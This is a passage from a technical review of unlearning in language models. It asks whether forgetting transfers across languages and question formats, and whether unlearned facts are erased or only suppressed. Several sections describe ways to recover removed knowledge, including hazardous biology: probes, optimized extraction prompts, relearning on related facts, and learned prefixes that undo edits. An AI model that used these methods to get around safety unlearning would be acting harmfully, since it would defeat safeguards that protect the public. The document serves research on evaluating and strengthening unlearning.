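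A further experiment suggests why the English score was so low. The model scored 33 points higher when it was asked in English but told to answer in Turkish, so it could apparently retrieve the facts from English questions but had trouble expressing them in English. Across language pairs, larger gains of this kind correlated with more transfer of forgetting, at 0.50.

In the Chinese row, the model had learned these facts from Chinese text only, so there is no obvious source for extra copies in other languages. Even so, unlearning in English, German, Turkish or Russian left the Chinese answers intact. Since transfer can fail even in a model taught in one language, its absence in a model taught in ten, like Aya, can't establish that the model holds ten copies.

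Script seems to be part of the explanation. An author's name usually looks alike in English, German and Turkish, but not in Russian or Chinese, and unlearning in English carried over more to facts taught in German or Turkish than unlearning in Russian or Chinese did. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* isolates the effect of script by writing Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters. Unlearning in English carried over better to Hindi in Latin letters than to the same Hindi in Devanagari. Much of what the languages share could therefore be recognition of the author's name. TOFU experiments can't rule this out because they unlearn everything about an author at once, which leaves no other facts about the same person to use as a control.

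### Where the change happens inside the model

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* also compares the model's internal vectors before and after unlearning. At each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the last-token vectors for the same question in two languages. Unlearning barely changed this similarity in the early and middle layers, but did change it in the later layers, where the model prepares its answer. They concluded that unlearning mostly leaves the shared representation intact and suppresses its expression.

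The vectors are weaker evidence for this than the answers are. Even unrelated questions had highly similar vectors in this model, so the measure may miss changes that affect a single fact. In a two-dimensional plot from the same work, the vectors for Chinese questions had clearly moved by layer 10. The researchers caution that similar vectors needn't mean the model retrieves the same facts.

An intervention supports their conclusion more directly. They estimated the average shift that unlearning causes, using English questions about different authors, and subtracted it as the unlearned model answered. This restored more than half of the lost score in English and some of it in the other languages. Because the shift came from questions about other people, it can't have supplied the missing answers, which must still have been in the model. In this case, the forgetting that spread between languages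 was at least partly suppression. Transfer between two query forms can therefore mean that the same suppression affects both, even when the stored fact is intact.

### Describing a person without the name

A query can also avoid the subject's name. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) gives a model one fact about an unnamed person and asks which of several other facts is true of the same person. Maharjan and Liu used 300 questions and answers to unlearn Elon Musk from Qwen3-8B, then tested it on items that the original model had solved by working out who the person was. The unlearned model still got 58% to 69% right, depending on the method. In about nine cases out of ten, it named Musk in its written reasoning.

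On the control items, which were similar questions about other people, accuracy fell from 100% to between 74% and 77%, so more than half of the drop for Musk may have been general damage. With two of the three methods, the model's answers to direct questions about Musk also overlapped with the correct answers almost as much as before (0.27 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.31). By that measure, the model had hardly forgotten the trained form, although the probability of the exact correct answers had fallen sharply. If the knowledge survived in the trained form, its survival in an untrained form is weak evidence of a leak.

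Maharjan and Liu also tested how the model found its answers, which is more informative about storage. They took 50 items that the model had solved and told it not to mention the person's name while reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. The awkward instruction may account for some of the drop, but the result suggests that the model often uses the description to find the name, then uses the name to recall the other facts. If so, the indirect query ends up using the same route as a direct one, and its success is not evidence of a second copy.

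The result was different for less famous people. After unlearning, the model got 60% to 90% of items about them right without ever naming them. Maharjan and Liu attribute this to direct links between a person's attributes. Such links would be an alternative store of the facts, which a forget set built around names might never reach. The model may also have found some answers by eliminating the other options.

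### Widening the forget set

If forgetting stays with the trained form, the obvious response is to train on more forms. Lu and Koehn, in *Learn and Unlearn*, found that false information taught in one language spread to others, and that unlearning on English data was not enough to remove it. A test of how the fact is stored is whether a wider forget set improves forgetting only on the forms it adds or also on forms it leaves out. Gains only on the added forms would be expected if the fact were stored in separate copies, but also if unlearning blocked each form separately. Gains on the other forms would suggest that the forms share a component.

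Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, widen the forget set automatically. They build a graph that connects training examples with similar meanings or gradients, or with the same people, relations or answers. They follow the strongest connections from the original forget set and add the examples they reach, which they unlearn less strongly. They compare this with the same training on the original forget set alone, and test both with seven types of prompts, including paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank questions, aliases and reversed questions.

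In the task of deleting whole answers from TOFU, widening the forget set reduced the share of prompts that still produced the answer from 93% to 47% in GPT-2 Medium and from 94% to 13% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For GPT-2, leakage fell in all seven prompt families in each of three deletion tasks. The added examples were ordinary questions and answers from the training data, so forgetting seems to have spread to new query forms, such as fill-in-the-blank prompts and reversed questions.

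The improvement could have less interesting explanations, however. With the original forget set, the model still leaked 93% of the time, so it had barely unlearned anything, and the wider set may simply have made the unlearning stronger. Many of the added examples were about the same author, so they could have weakened the model's representation of that person rather than the target fact. Some of the improvement may also come from general damage to the model. In one version, where a smaller model extracted the facts for the graph, leakage fell to 50%, but the score for answers the model should have kept fell from 73 to 30.

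A cleaner test unlearns facts in some query forms and withholds others. Lizzo and Heck did this for languages in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. They unlearned the same facts in every language except one, then tested that one. Forgetting in the withheld language was better than after unlearning in a single language, whichever language they withheld. This is the best evidence here that the gains spread to forms left out of unlearning. But unlearning in several languages also uses more training data, so a fair comparison would use the same number of examples in one language, reworded to avoid repetition.

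The same design would work for question formats. A researcher could unlearn a fact using direct questions, fill-in-the-blank prompts and true-or-false statements, test it with multiple-choice questions, and compare the result with that of unlearning on an equal number of reworded direct questions. If each format has its own copy of the fact, the added variety should make little difference to the multiple-choice result. If the formats share one copy, variety could help by making it harder for training to succeed by blocking the fact in only one format.

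### What uneven transfer supports

Transfer is often stronger in one direction than in the other. In one of the Aya experiments, unlearning in Russian reduced the probability of correct English answers to 20% of its previous value, while unlearning in English reduced the Russian figure only to 38%. In the Qwen experiments, unlearning in English usually carried over to other languages the most. Such asymmetry may look like a sign of separate storage, since one might expect two query forms that use the same representation to affect each other equally.

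Unequal transfer between two query forms doesn't imply that they use separate copies of the fact, because it also occurs in the toy model with one store. Suppose that form A has access strength 2, form B has access strength 1, and the stored fact has strength 2. A very small training step of size ε on A lowers the store and A's access strength by 2ε each. A's log-odds then drop by 8ε and B's by 2ε, a transfer ratio of 0.25. A step of the same size on B lowers the store by ε and B's access strength by 2ε. B's log-odds then drop by 5ε and A's by 2ε, a ratio of 0.4.

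Overlapping copies can also produce asymmetric carryover. If the neurons for A respond twice as strongly as those for B and the two patterns have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the carryover ratio is 0.25 from A to B and 1 from B to A. Both accounts predict asymmetry whenever some query forms have better access to the fact than others, which is nearly always the case.

Transfer beyond the controls is more informative, because it is evidence against completely separate copies. For languages, the results for Turkish in Qwen and for French and Korean in Aya rule out such copies fairly convincingly. For question formats, the evidence comes mainly from gradient ascent in Llama 3, where about half of the forgetting on fill-in-the-blank questions carried over to multiple-choice questions. This evidence is weaker because the same procedure produced almost no transfer in Mistral.

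None of these results identifies the part that the forms share, so the matrix is more useful for deciding where to look for it. If forgetting transfers strongly between two forms, with little damage to unrelated facts and other knowledge of the same subject intact, that pair is a good place to search for a component that carries the fact for both.

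## Telling a blocked route from a second copy

Suppose an unlearned model fails to answer when asked for Stephen King's birth year but still picks 1947 from a list. Examining the open-question route can help explain why, but more multiple-choice tests won't. If training only blocked that route, the birth year should still be in the parameters that serve it, and perhaps in the model's internal activity while it fails to answer. If training erased a copy that only open questions use, the year should be missing from both.

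If the year could be found on the open-question route, one store and a block would be enough to explain the leak. A second copy might still exist, but the explanation wouldn't need it. If the year were really gone from that route, the model would have to be using something else to answer multiple-choice questions, which would be strong evidence for separate copies. But it is hard to show that the year is gone, since a good enough block will also hide it from the researcher's tests.

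### Reading the hidden activity

A *probe* is a small extra model that researchers train to read information from a network's internal vectors. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained one for each layer of several unlearned models. They started each probe as a copy of the model's output layer, trained it to produce the forgotten answers to 80% of the questions, and tested it on the remaining 20%. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with negative preference optimization answered 2004, but the probe three layers below the top gave the correct year, 2005.

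Results were similar on invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology. For example, most of the unlearned models had almost stopped reproducing the news articles, but probes at several layers still recovered a good deal of the text.

The researchers also proved that a model can hide an answer in this way. The model's last step turns a vector into a score for every token, and adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the vector in some direction raises all the scores equally, information along that direction has no effect on the output. The proof shows that a model can suppress an answer without erasing it, but not that unlearning usually causes this.

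If a probe can read the year while the model is answering an open question, a blocked route is more likely, unless the probe supplied the answer itself. The study's main comparisons are with the model before unlearning, not with a model that never learned the facts. The invented-author test had 400 questions about only 20 people, so a probe could have learned what a typical answer looks like and used that to guess some of the others. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes one check, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe learns those well too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

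A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work in which probes accurately read properties that the model didn't need for its task. Researchers usually address this by removing the information from the vectors and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. For King, a researcher could find the part of the vector that encodes 1947 during open questions, then remove it during multiple-choice questions. If the model stopped picking 1947 but still answered other questions, the two question forms would probably share that information.

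A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Simple probes did badly on models trained with RMU, but carefully worded prompts could still extract the information. Reisizadeh and colleagues later recovered more from RMU models with probes that write out whole answers. Training could also block a route before it reaches the store. The model would then never look up King's birth year, so no probe could find it in the activity, even if the store were intact.

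However, the block may often occur in the later layers. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, a model's vectors for the same question were almost identical before and after unlearning through the first two-thirds of the layers.

### Comparing the stored values

Researchers can also examine the parameters to see whether unlearning changed the value vectors in the feed-forward layers or only their *coefficients*, the weights that depend on how well the keys match the input.

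Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They made Llama 2 and OLMo, both with about 7 billion parameters, unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using direct preference optimization or gradient difference. Then they restored one component at a time to its original state, usually across five neighbouring layers, and measured

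recovery = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

where the error is the distance between the scores that the unlearned and original models give to the next tokens. A recovery of 1 means that the original behaviour has fully returned.

| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
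| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve knowledge but left the value vectors essentially unchanged. The first row is weaker support for this than it looks. If training had reduced both a value and its coefficient to zero, restoring only the value would have no effect, because the layer would still multiply it by zero. The last row is better evidence because those models still used the value vectors from after unlearning, so those vectors must work almost as well as the originals.

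However, the restored coefficients and attention outputs came from the original model, which knew the answers. In the last layers, the coefficients largely determine which words the model will produce. Copying them into the unlearned model may therefore supply the answer instead of uncovering one that was still there.

The fact may also depend on the keys. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, analyse a small model whose value vectors never change, so its feed-forward layer learns facts entirely through the keys. Comparing value vectors in that model would show no difference even if training had erased every fact. In real models, training changes both keys and values, and attention heads also store some associations, so a fact can be damaged even when its value vectors are intact.

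Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two models about invented authors while allowing only a random 10% of the value vectors to change, so they knew which vectors had learned the facts. They then unlearned the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, the choice made no significant difference to how well the models forgot the target facts and kept the rest. Changing vectors that never learned a fact can apparently cancel its effect. A large change in some value vectors during unlearning therefore doesn't show that they held the fact, and the vectors that did hold it may be untouched.

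The comparison is more useful when researchers run it on two query forms. Suppose restoring a set of parameters in the unlearned model lets it give King's birth year on open questions again. Suppose also that putting the unlearned versions of those parameters into the original model stops it from giving the year on open questions but not on multiple choice. That would favour separate copies, although the parameters could instead be a path that only open questions use to reach a shared store. If the original model can still answer both forms after the swap, the damage from unlearning can't be in those parameters.

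### Retraining on other forgotten facts

A block that covers a whole form of query should be easy to lift by retraining on other facts. For example, if a model has learned to refuse open questions about a hundred people, retraining it to answer questions about eighty of them may also bring back its answers about the other twenty. Training on the eighty can't restore facts about the twenty that are no longer anywhere in the model.

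Deeb and Roger built their test on this idea. They made Llama 3 unlearn sets of facts that don't imply one another, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested the remaining fifth. They define

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the untouched facts. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, as long as unlearning hadn't done much damage to other knowledge. Most of the information must still have been in the parameters.

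Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but retrained and tested the model on multiple choice. If the model stored a separate copy of each fact for each form, unlearning could have erased the sentence copy and only disturbed the multiple-choice copy, which retraining then repaired. The result therefore doesn't show which copy survived. To compare the two explanations, researchers need to retrain and test the model on the same form used for unlearning.

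Even then, retraining could teach the model to answer open questions from the multiple-choice copy. Testing facts that the model learned in only one form would help rule this out, because the model has no other copy of them to use.

If the untouched facts stay forgotten, the result is only weak evidence for separate copies. Training could have blocked each fact individually, in which case lifting the block on one person would not restore facts about another.

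*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that retraining on questions about other people restored the forgotten answers, as long as the questions had the same sentence structure as the forget set. These questions contain none of the forgotten answers, so retraining is very unlikely to have taught the answers again. The result is consistent with a block on that whole format.

That argument requires the retraining facts to be independent, and those in popular benchmarks may not be. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* reports an experiment with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. After training on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, the model answered questions about the others more accurately. It can't have been remembering the answers, so the benchmark must contain patterns that help a model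 guess. The same patterns could help a probe or make an unlearned model appear to recover knowledge. A researcher should therefore give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts, and count only the unlearned model's improvement beyond that model's.

Researchers sometimes retrain a model on the forgotten fact and measure how quickly it returns. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows how small the difference in relearning speed can be. One version of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the correct answers to invented questions. Another saw the same names and answers but never learned which belonged together, and a third learned wrong answers. All three then trained on thousands of unrelated facts, which made them partly forget.

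In Zhou's study of ordinary forgetting, a model relearned facts it had once learned with about 18% fewer training updates. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so the saving seems to come from having learned the fact, not from practice with the question. But a model can learn a new fact nearly as fast, so quick relearning is weak evidence unless it is compared with how fast the model learns facts it was never taught. Deliberate unlearning could also leave a larger or smaller trace than ordinary forgetting.

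### What counts as recovery

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* shows that brief retraining can restore accuracy on option letters but not on answer texts. This gap was clearest after negative preference optimization. A prompt designed to extract forgotten biology knowledge produced a similar gap, with 53.9% accuracy when the researchers scored option letters and 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

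Choosing a letter and writing an answer are effectively two query forms. A model that can again choose the right letter has regained one route to the fact, or perhaps has only become better at eliminating wrong options. If unlearning used open questions, the main test of recovery should too. Multiple-choice scores are a useful comparison, and the researchers recommend reporting leakage across formats for this reason.

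The extraction prompt may also have added information. The researchers estimate that its 100 tokens could hold about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to specify the correct answers it obtained. The prompt therefore had room for the answers, though the calculation doesn't show that it contained them. In a separate test, the researchers optimized a prompt on a model overfitted to the test questions. That prompt raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

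### One prefix, many original answers

A prompt is stronger evidence when it works on facts it wasn't built for. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been edited to give false answers in place of correct ones, such as "midfielder" for a player who is a quarterback. They learned a single input prefix from 1,000 edited facts and placed it before questions about 1,000 others. Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the model's original top prediction for about 80% of the new facts. A version made of ordinary text restored 49%.

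The researchers used the same prefix for every question and hadn't trained it on the test facts, so it can't have contained a separate answer for each. The model's unchanged parameters must have supplied most of the answers. A prefix trained on one editing method also worked on others, which suggests that different edits suppress the original answers in similar ways.

This favours a blocked route, since the original answers returned on the kind of prompt that the edits had changed. But a prefix alters the internal vectors that the edit responds to. In models edited with a method called MEMIT, the prefix reduced the edit's measured contribution by 64% to 87%. The model might then have used the original store, or another copy that the edit had missed. The reduction was about as large for facts whose original answers didn't return, so weakening the edit can't be the whole explanation.

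The same prefixes also raised the average share of correct answers in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1%. Part of the recovery in edited models may therefore come from making facts easier to retrieve in general, rather than from undoing the edit. A fair test would also apply the prefix to the unedited model. Baser and colleagues also caution that recovering an answer doesn't show that any particular internal representation survived.

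### Facts that a model stores but doesn't reach

Those gains in unedited models fit a wider pattern in which models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored, even without unlearning. A blocked route is therefore not an unusual explanation to propose.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually produce it when given the original text leading up to it. They counted it as *known* only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first.

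Facts from little-read pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of them, close to the 99.5% for popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded, compared with 84.6% for popular pages. Reversed questions were also harder when the model had to produce the answer, but not in multiple choice. When models could reason first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, and far fewer of those they hadn't encoded.

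Calderon and colleagues read these as failures to find a stored fact, but the separate-copies account can explain many of them too. A model with one copy that continues the Wikipedia text and no copy that answers a reversed question would still meet their definition of encoding. Their tests of wording are more helpful. Results did not differ significantly between questions close to the source text and more natural rewordings, so it is unlikely that each wording has its own copy.

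In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) looked inside models that had this problem. They trained models on new facts and then asked questions that combined two of them. After learning biomedical facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 99.6% of the direct questions but only 12.4% of the two-step ones. They call this difference the *Knowing–Using Gap*.

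The researchers then took the vector for the question's subject from one layer and inserted it at another, within the same model and question. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 50.4%. Across six models and two subject areas, it rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. These figures are upper limits, because they come from the most effective layers. But the insertion added no outside information, so the model already had what it needed and was processing it at the wrong depth.

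A similar test, moving vectors within the unlearned model, could help with unlearning. Hong and colleagues copied activity from a model that knew the answer, but this test would add no new information. If it brought back King's birth year on an open question, and random changes of the same size did not, that would be good evidence of a blocked route. Failure would be weaker evidence against one, since the block might be somewhere the test doesn't reach.

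Xu and Chen's theory suggests how one route can serve many facts. Their one-layer transformer first reads statements that may express the same relation in several ways, such as "was born in" and "comes from". It then trains on questions about some of the subjects. They prove that, with enough questions, the question format starts to activate the features that the model has already learned for those phrases. It can then answer questions about other subjects as well, without learning their facts again. The error on those other facts is at most

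R × exp(−nK² / 2R²)

where R is the number of possible phrases, K the number used for each common fact, and n the number of facts in the question training. With R = 10, n = 500 and K = 1, the limit is 0.82, which guarantees very little. With K = 2 it falls below 0.001. If there are too few questions to cover the phrases, the model can keep a fact in its parameters and still be unable to answer a question about it.

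The theory doesn't cover unlearning, but it offers a plausible explanation for Deeb and Roger's result. If unlearning weakens the connection between a question format and the stored relation, it affects many facts at once, and retraining on some of those facts could repair the connection for all of them. The proof uses a much simplified model, though experiments with GPT-2 showed the predicted benefits of more questions and more varied phrasing.

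### A design that avoids these faults

A more decisive experiment would control how the model learned each fact:

1. Teach a model invented facts with random answers, some only as open questions and others as both open questions and multiple choice. Keep a copy of the model that never learns them.
2. Unlearn the facts on open questions until their log-odds have fallen by a set amount. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) likewise matches models on how much they have forgotten before comparing their recovery.
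3. Retrain on open questions about some of the forgotten facts and test the rest. Do the same with the copy that never learned them.
4. Train probes on facts that unlearning left alone, then use them on the forgotten ones, so that the probes never see a forgotten answer.
5. Score written answers, option letters and option texts separately.

If the untouched facts taught only as open questions return, and the copy that was never taught them improves less, training probably blocked the route. If only the facts taught in both forms return, retraining has probably connected open questions to the multiple-choice copy. If neither group returns and multiple choice still works, a lost copy becomes more likely, though blocks on individual facts would produce the same result.

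A drawback of this control is that the facts come from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found signs that such facts are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining, so even if unlearning removed a copy in this experiment, that wouldn't show that it had removed a model's copy of King's birth year.

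## Locating the parameters that each route uses

Researchers can also look for stored facts in a model before any unlearning, by switching off parts of the network and recording which answers change. They have found some parts that affect many questions about a subject and others that affect one fact in only one query form. However, these findings come from different models, and each search was designed to find one kind of part or the other.

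### A neuron for each subject

Yona and colleagues call their neurons for single people, places and works *entity cells*. A neuron here is one key in a feed-forward layer together with its value. To find the one for Barack Obama, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama" and recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of the name. They converted each activity to z, the number of standard deviations above that neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts, and ranked the neurons by

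stability score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron whose z has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 5, it scores only 20. The score therefore favours neurons that respond strongly to Obama whatever the phrase asks about him.

The search covered all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, yet 99% of the top neurons were in the first six. To test how Obama's neuron affects recall, the researchers multiplied its activity by a factor that they gradually lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, recall of facts about Obama had fallen from 1 to 0.123, on a scale based on the model's performance with an unfamiliar name in place of his. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

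A negative multiplier makes a neuron write the opposite of its usual vector, which does more than remove the neuron. This could disrupt recall even if the model could recall the fact without the neuron. The test therefore shows that recall is sensitive to the neuron, but not that recall needs it.

The injection test is more convincing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many subjects. They then pushed one neuron towards its usual value for a particular subject, such as Obama. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. On questions that the model could answer with the name, injecting the right neuron recovered the answer 63.3% of the time. The average vector alone, or another subject's neuron, did so 1.8% of the time. Injecting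 one neuron per subject worked for 41 of 79 subjects, and injecting the five highest-ranked neurons worked for 42. The 63.3% is probably optimistic, since the researchers tried nine injection strengths and kept the best one for each subject.

The same neuron ranked first for "FBI" and its full form, just as Obama's neuron responded to misspellings of his name and the Paris neuron responded to the city's name in other languages. However, the published list of neurons suggests that some respond partly to a word. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The search measures activity at the end of the name, where both names in each pair have the same word. A shared word can't explain the FBI result, because the full name doesn't contain the acronym.

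The effects were much weaker outside the Qwen family:

| Model | Neurons whose reversal selectively damaged recall, out of 200 | Of these, subjects for which injection worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, reversing a neuron also damaged recall about the control subject. In the four models from other families, altered names led to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Those models may spread each subject over several neurons, and a search that ranks neurons one by one could miss this.

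Even in Qwen, the shared representation is of Obama rather than of any particular fact about him, since the same neuron affects recall of his wife, his birthplace and his party. The tests varied the name and the language much more than the query form, because every question required the model to produce the answer itself. One could extend them by reversing Stephen King's neuron and asking for his birth year in every query form, including multiple choice.

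### Combining a subject with a relation

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated the parts of a model that represent a subject from those that represent a relation. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the model Gemma 2 2B, they linked features in neighbouring layers when their activity had a correlation above 0.9. After discarding features that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a component.

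Prompts about China's capital activated one component for China and another for capital cities. Prompts about China's currency activated the same main China component. When the China component was switched off, the model named other capitals instead of Beijing, most often Madrid. When the Nigeria component was also strengthened, the model answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. Across ten countries, replacing the country in this way worked 96% of the time, replacing the relation 93%, and replacing both 90%.

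The researchers used incomplete sentences to find the components and then tested them on direct questions, so these two query forms appear to share them. The country components mostly began in the first layer, while the relation components were mostly in later layers. The component for capitals can't by itself contain the fact that China's capital is Beijing, because it also helps to produce "Abuja" for Nigeria. The model must combine it with the country component somewhere to get the answer, and the experiment doesn't show whether a multiple-choice item would use the same step.

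### Masks for one fact in one query form

Elhelo and colleagues looked for parts of a model that matter for one fact in one query form and for nothing else. They trained a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that switches each feed-forward neuron and attention head on or off, while leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. For the capital of France asked as an open question, the training rewarded four properties:

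1. **Necessity.** With the selected parts switched off, the probability of "Paris" should fall to the level of guessing. That level is 0 for an open question, 25% for a choice of four and 50% for a true-or-false statement.
2. **Sufficiency.** The researchers replaced "France" with meaningless letters, so that the model couldn't tell which country the question was about. They then copied in the activity that the selected parts had on the normal question. The model should now answer "Paris" as confidently as before.
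3. **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect other countries' capitals in open questions, or the capital of France in other query forms.
4. **Sparsity.** The mask should select as few parts as possible.

The training minimized the sum of four penalties, one for falling short on each property, with the sparsity penalty weighted by 10. The researchers used only facts that the model answered reliably in every form. They trained each mask on five phrasings per form, tested it on two others, and held back a quarter of the other facts for testing. For each fact, they trained the masks for the different query forms one after another and barred each mask from selecting parts that an earlier mask had selected.

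They found such masks for five relations, including countries and their capitals, and companies and their headquarters. In a representative case, the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the query form. Accuracy on the same fact in other forms, and on other facts in the same form, changed by at most 8%. In the sufficiency test, copying in the activity recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing.

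The separation was less complete in some cases. In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, the drop on the target ranged from 93% to 10%. For official languages in that model, copying in the parts selected for fill-in-the-blank sentences also recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions, so the two forms probably share some parts.

### Which query forms are hardest to separate

To compare query forms, Elhelo and colleagues calculated an *entanglement score* for each mask, where 0 would mean perfect separation. The score averages three numbers: the share of the target's accuracy that remains after the ablation, the average change in other facts, and the average change in the same fact under other forms. If an ablation removes 70% of the target's accuracy, changes other facts by 3% and changes other forms by 6%, the score is (0.30 + 0.03 + 0.06)/3 = 0.13.

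| Query form | Average entanglement score |
|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.09 |
| Open questions | 0.12 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 0.13 |
| Multiple choice | 0.15 |
| Choosing the option that is *not* correct | 0.24 |
| True or false | 0.25 |

Forms in which the model chooses an answer averaged 0.21, compared with 0.11 for forms in which it generates one. Most of this gap comes from the last two rows. Ordinary multiple choice, the form in which King's birth year leaked, scored only slightly higher than open questions.

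The score also counts incomplete suppression as entanglement. Rejecting a wrong option takes less knowledge than producing the right answer, so a model may still choose correctly after losing much of its knowledge. It would then get a high score even if its query forms shared nothing.

True-or-false statements also require a judgement that open questions don't. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) identified components common to three judging tasks and found that checking factual claims used them too, far more in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen2.5-7B. The overlap between the components that two query forms use may therefore depend on the model as well as on the forms.

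Elhelo and colleagues then let the models reason in writing before answering. On questions about which country a landmark is in, switching off the parts for the query form being tested cut Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 20% to 72% when it answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. They also switched off the parts for whichever other query form did the most harm. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% without reasoning and by 11% to 31% with it.

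They conclude that reasoning draws on the parts used for several query forms. That seems plausible, because a model that writes "the Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" before choosing an option has completed a sentence and can then match an option to it. Reasoning could help an unlearned model get around a blocked route in the same way. But a longer answer also gives any damage more chances to cause a mistake. Switching off an equal number of random parts during reasoning would show how much of the extra loss is due to the answer's length.

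### Whether the masks show separate copies

Elhelo and colleagues argue that if facts were in a shared store with a separate reader for each query form, damaging the reader for open questions would impair recall of every fact in open questions, and damaging the store would impair recall of the affected fact in every form. Their ablations had neither effect, so they infer that the parts they ablated are specific to the combination of fact and form.

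This rules out that the masks found only a general reader or the whole of a shared store. But the training penalized both kinds of damage. If one neuron had been essential to recalling France's capital in every query form, the specificity term would have penalized every mask that included it. So the masks could lack shared parts even if the model has them. Testing on new phrasings and facts guards against overfitting but doesn't remove this selection bias.

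A mask can even look specific when every neuron in it serves both routes. Suppose four neurons, a, b, c and d, each have an activity of 1 when the model processes a fact, and that

log-odds on route A = 2a + 2b + 2c − 2d

log-odds on route B = 2a − 2b + 2c + 2d

Routes A and B both start at 4. Switching off neurons a and b lowers A to 0 but leaves B at 4, because their effects on B cancel. Likewise, switching off c and d lowers B to 0 and leaves A at 4. With all four neurons off, restoring a and b brings back only A, and restoring c and d brings back only B. The two masks, one containing a and b and the other c and d, share no neurons and pass the tests of necessity, sufficiency and route specificity, yet every neuron contributes to both routes.

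Switching off the neurons one at a time would reveal this. Switching off a lowers both routes to 2, while switching off b lowers A to 2 and raises B to 6. If the routes had separate copies, switching off any part of A's mask would leave B unchanged. The two-node example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also requires interventions on single nodes. Researchers could check the masks the same way by switching off random halves of each one.

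Masks for different query forms of the same fact had little in common even after Elhelo and colleagues dropped the rule that barred masks from reusing parts. On average, 5% of the neurons in at least one of two masks were in both, compared with 0.4% for random selections from the same layers. However, the specificity term still discouraged overlap, and the 5% is hard to interpret without knowing how much two masks for the *same* query form would overlap.

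In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023), Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues searched GPT-2 several times for the parameters behind the same small set of facts, each time from a different random start. Elhelo and colleagues adapted this method. Masks over neurons overlapped by 34% to 44%, but masks over individual weights overlapped by only 3% to 4%. Removing the weights in one mask raised the model's perplexity on the facts by 379. (Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model's prediction is spread across.) Removing the weights in three masks together raised it by 1,984, while removing only the weights common to all three raised it by 8. The search evidently found several almost separate sets of weights whose removal damages the same knowledge.

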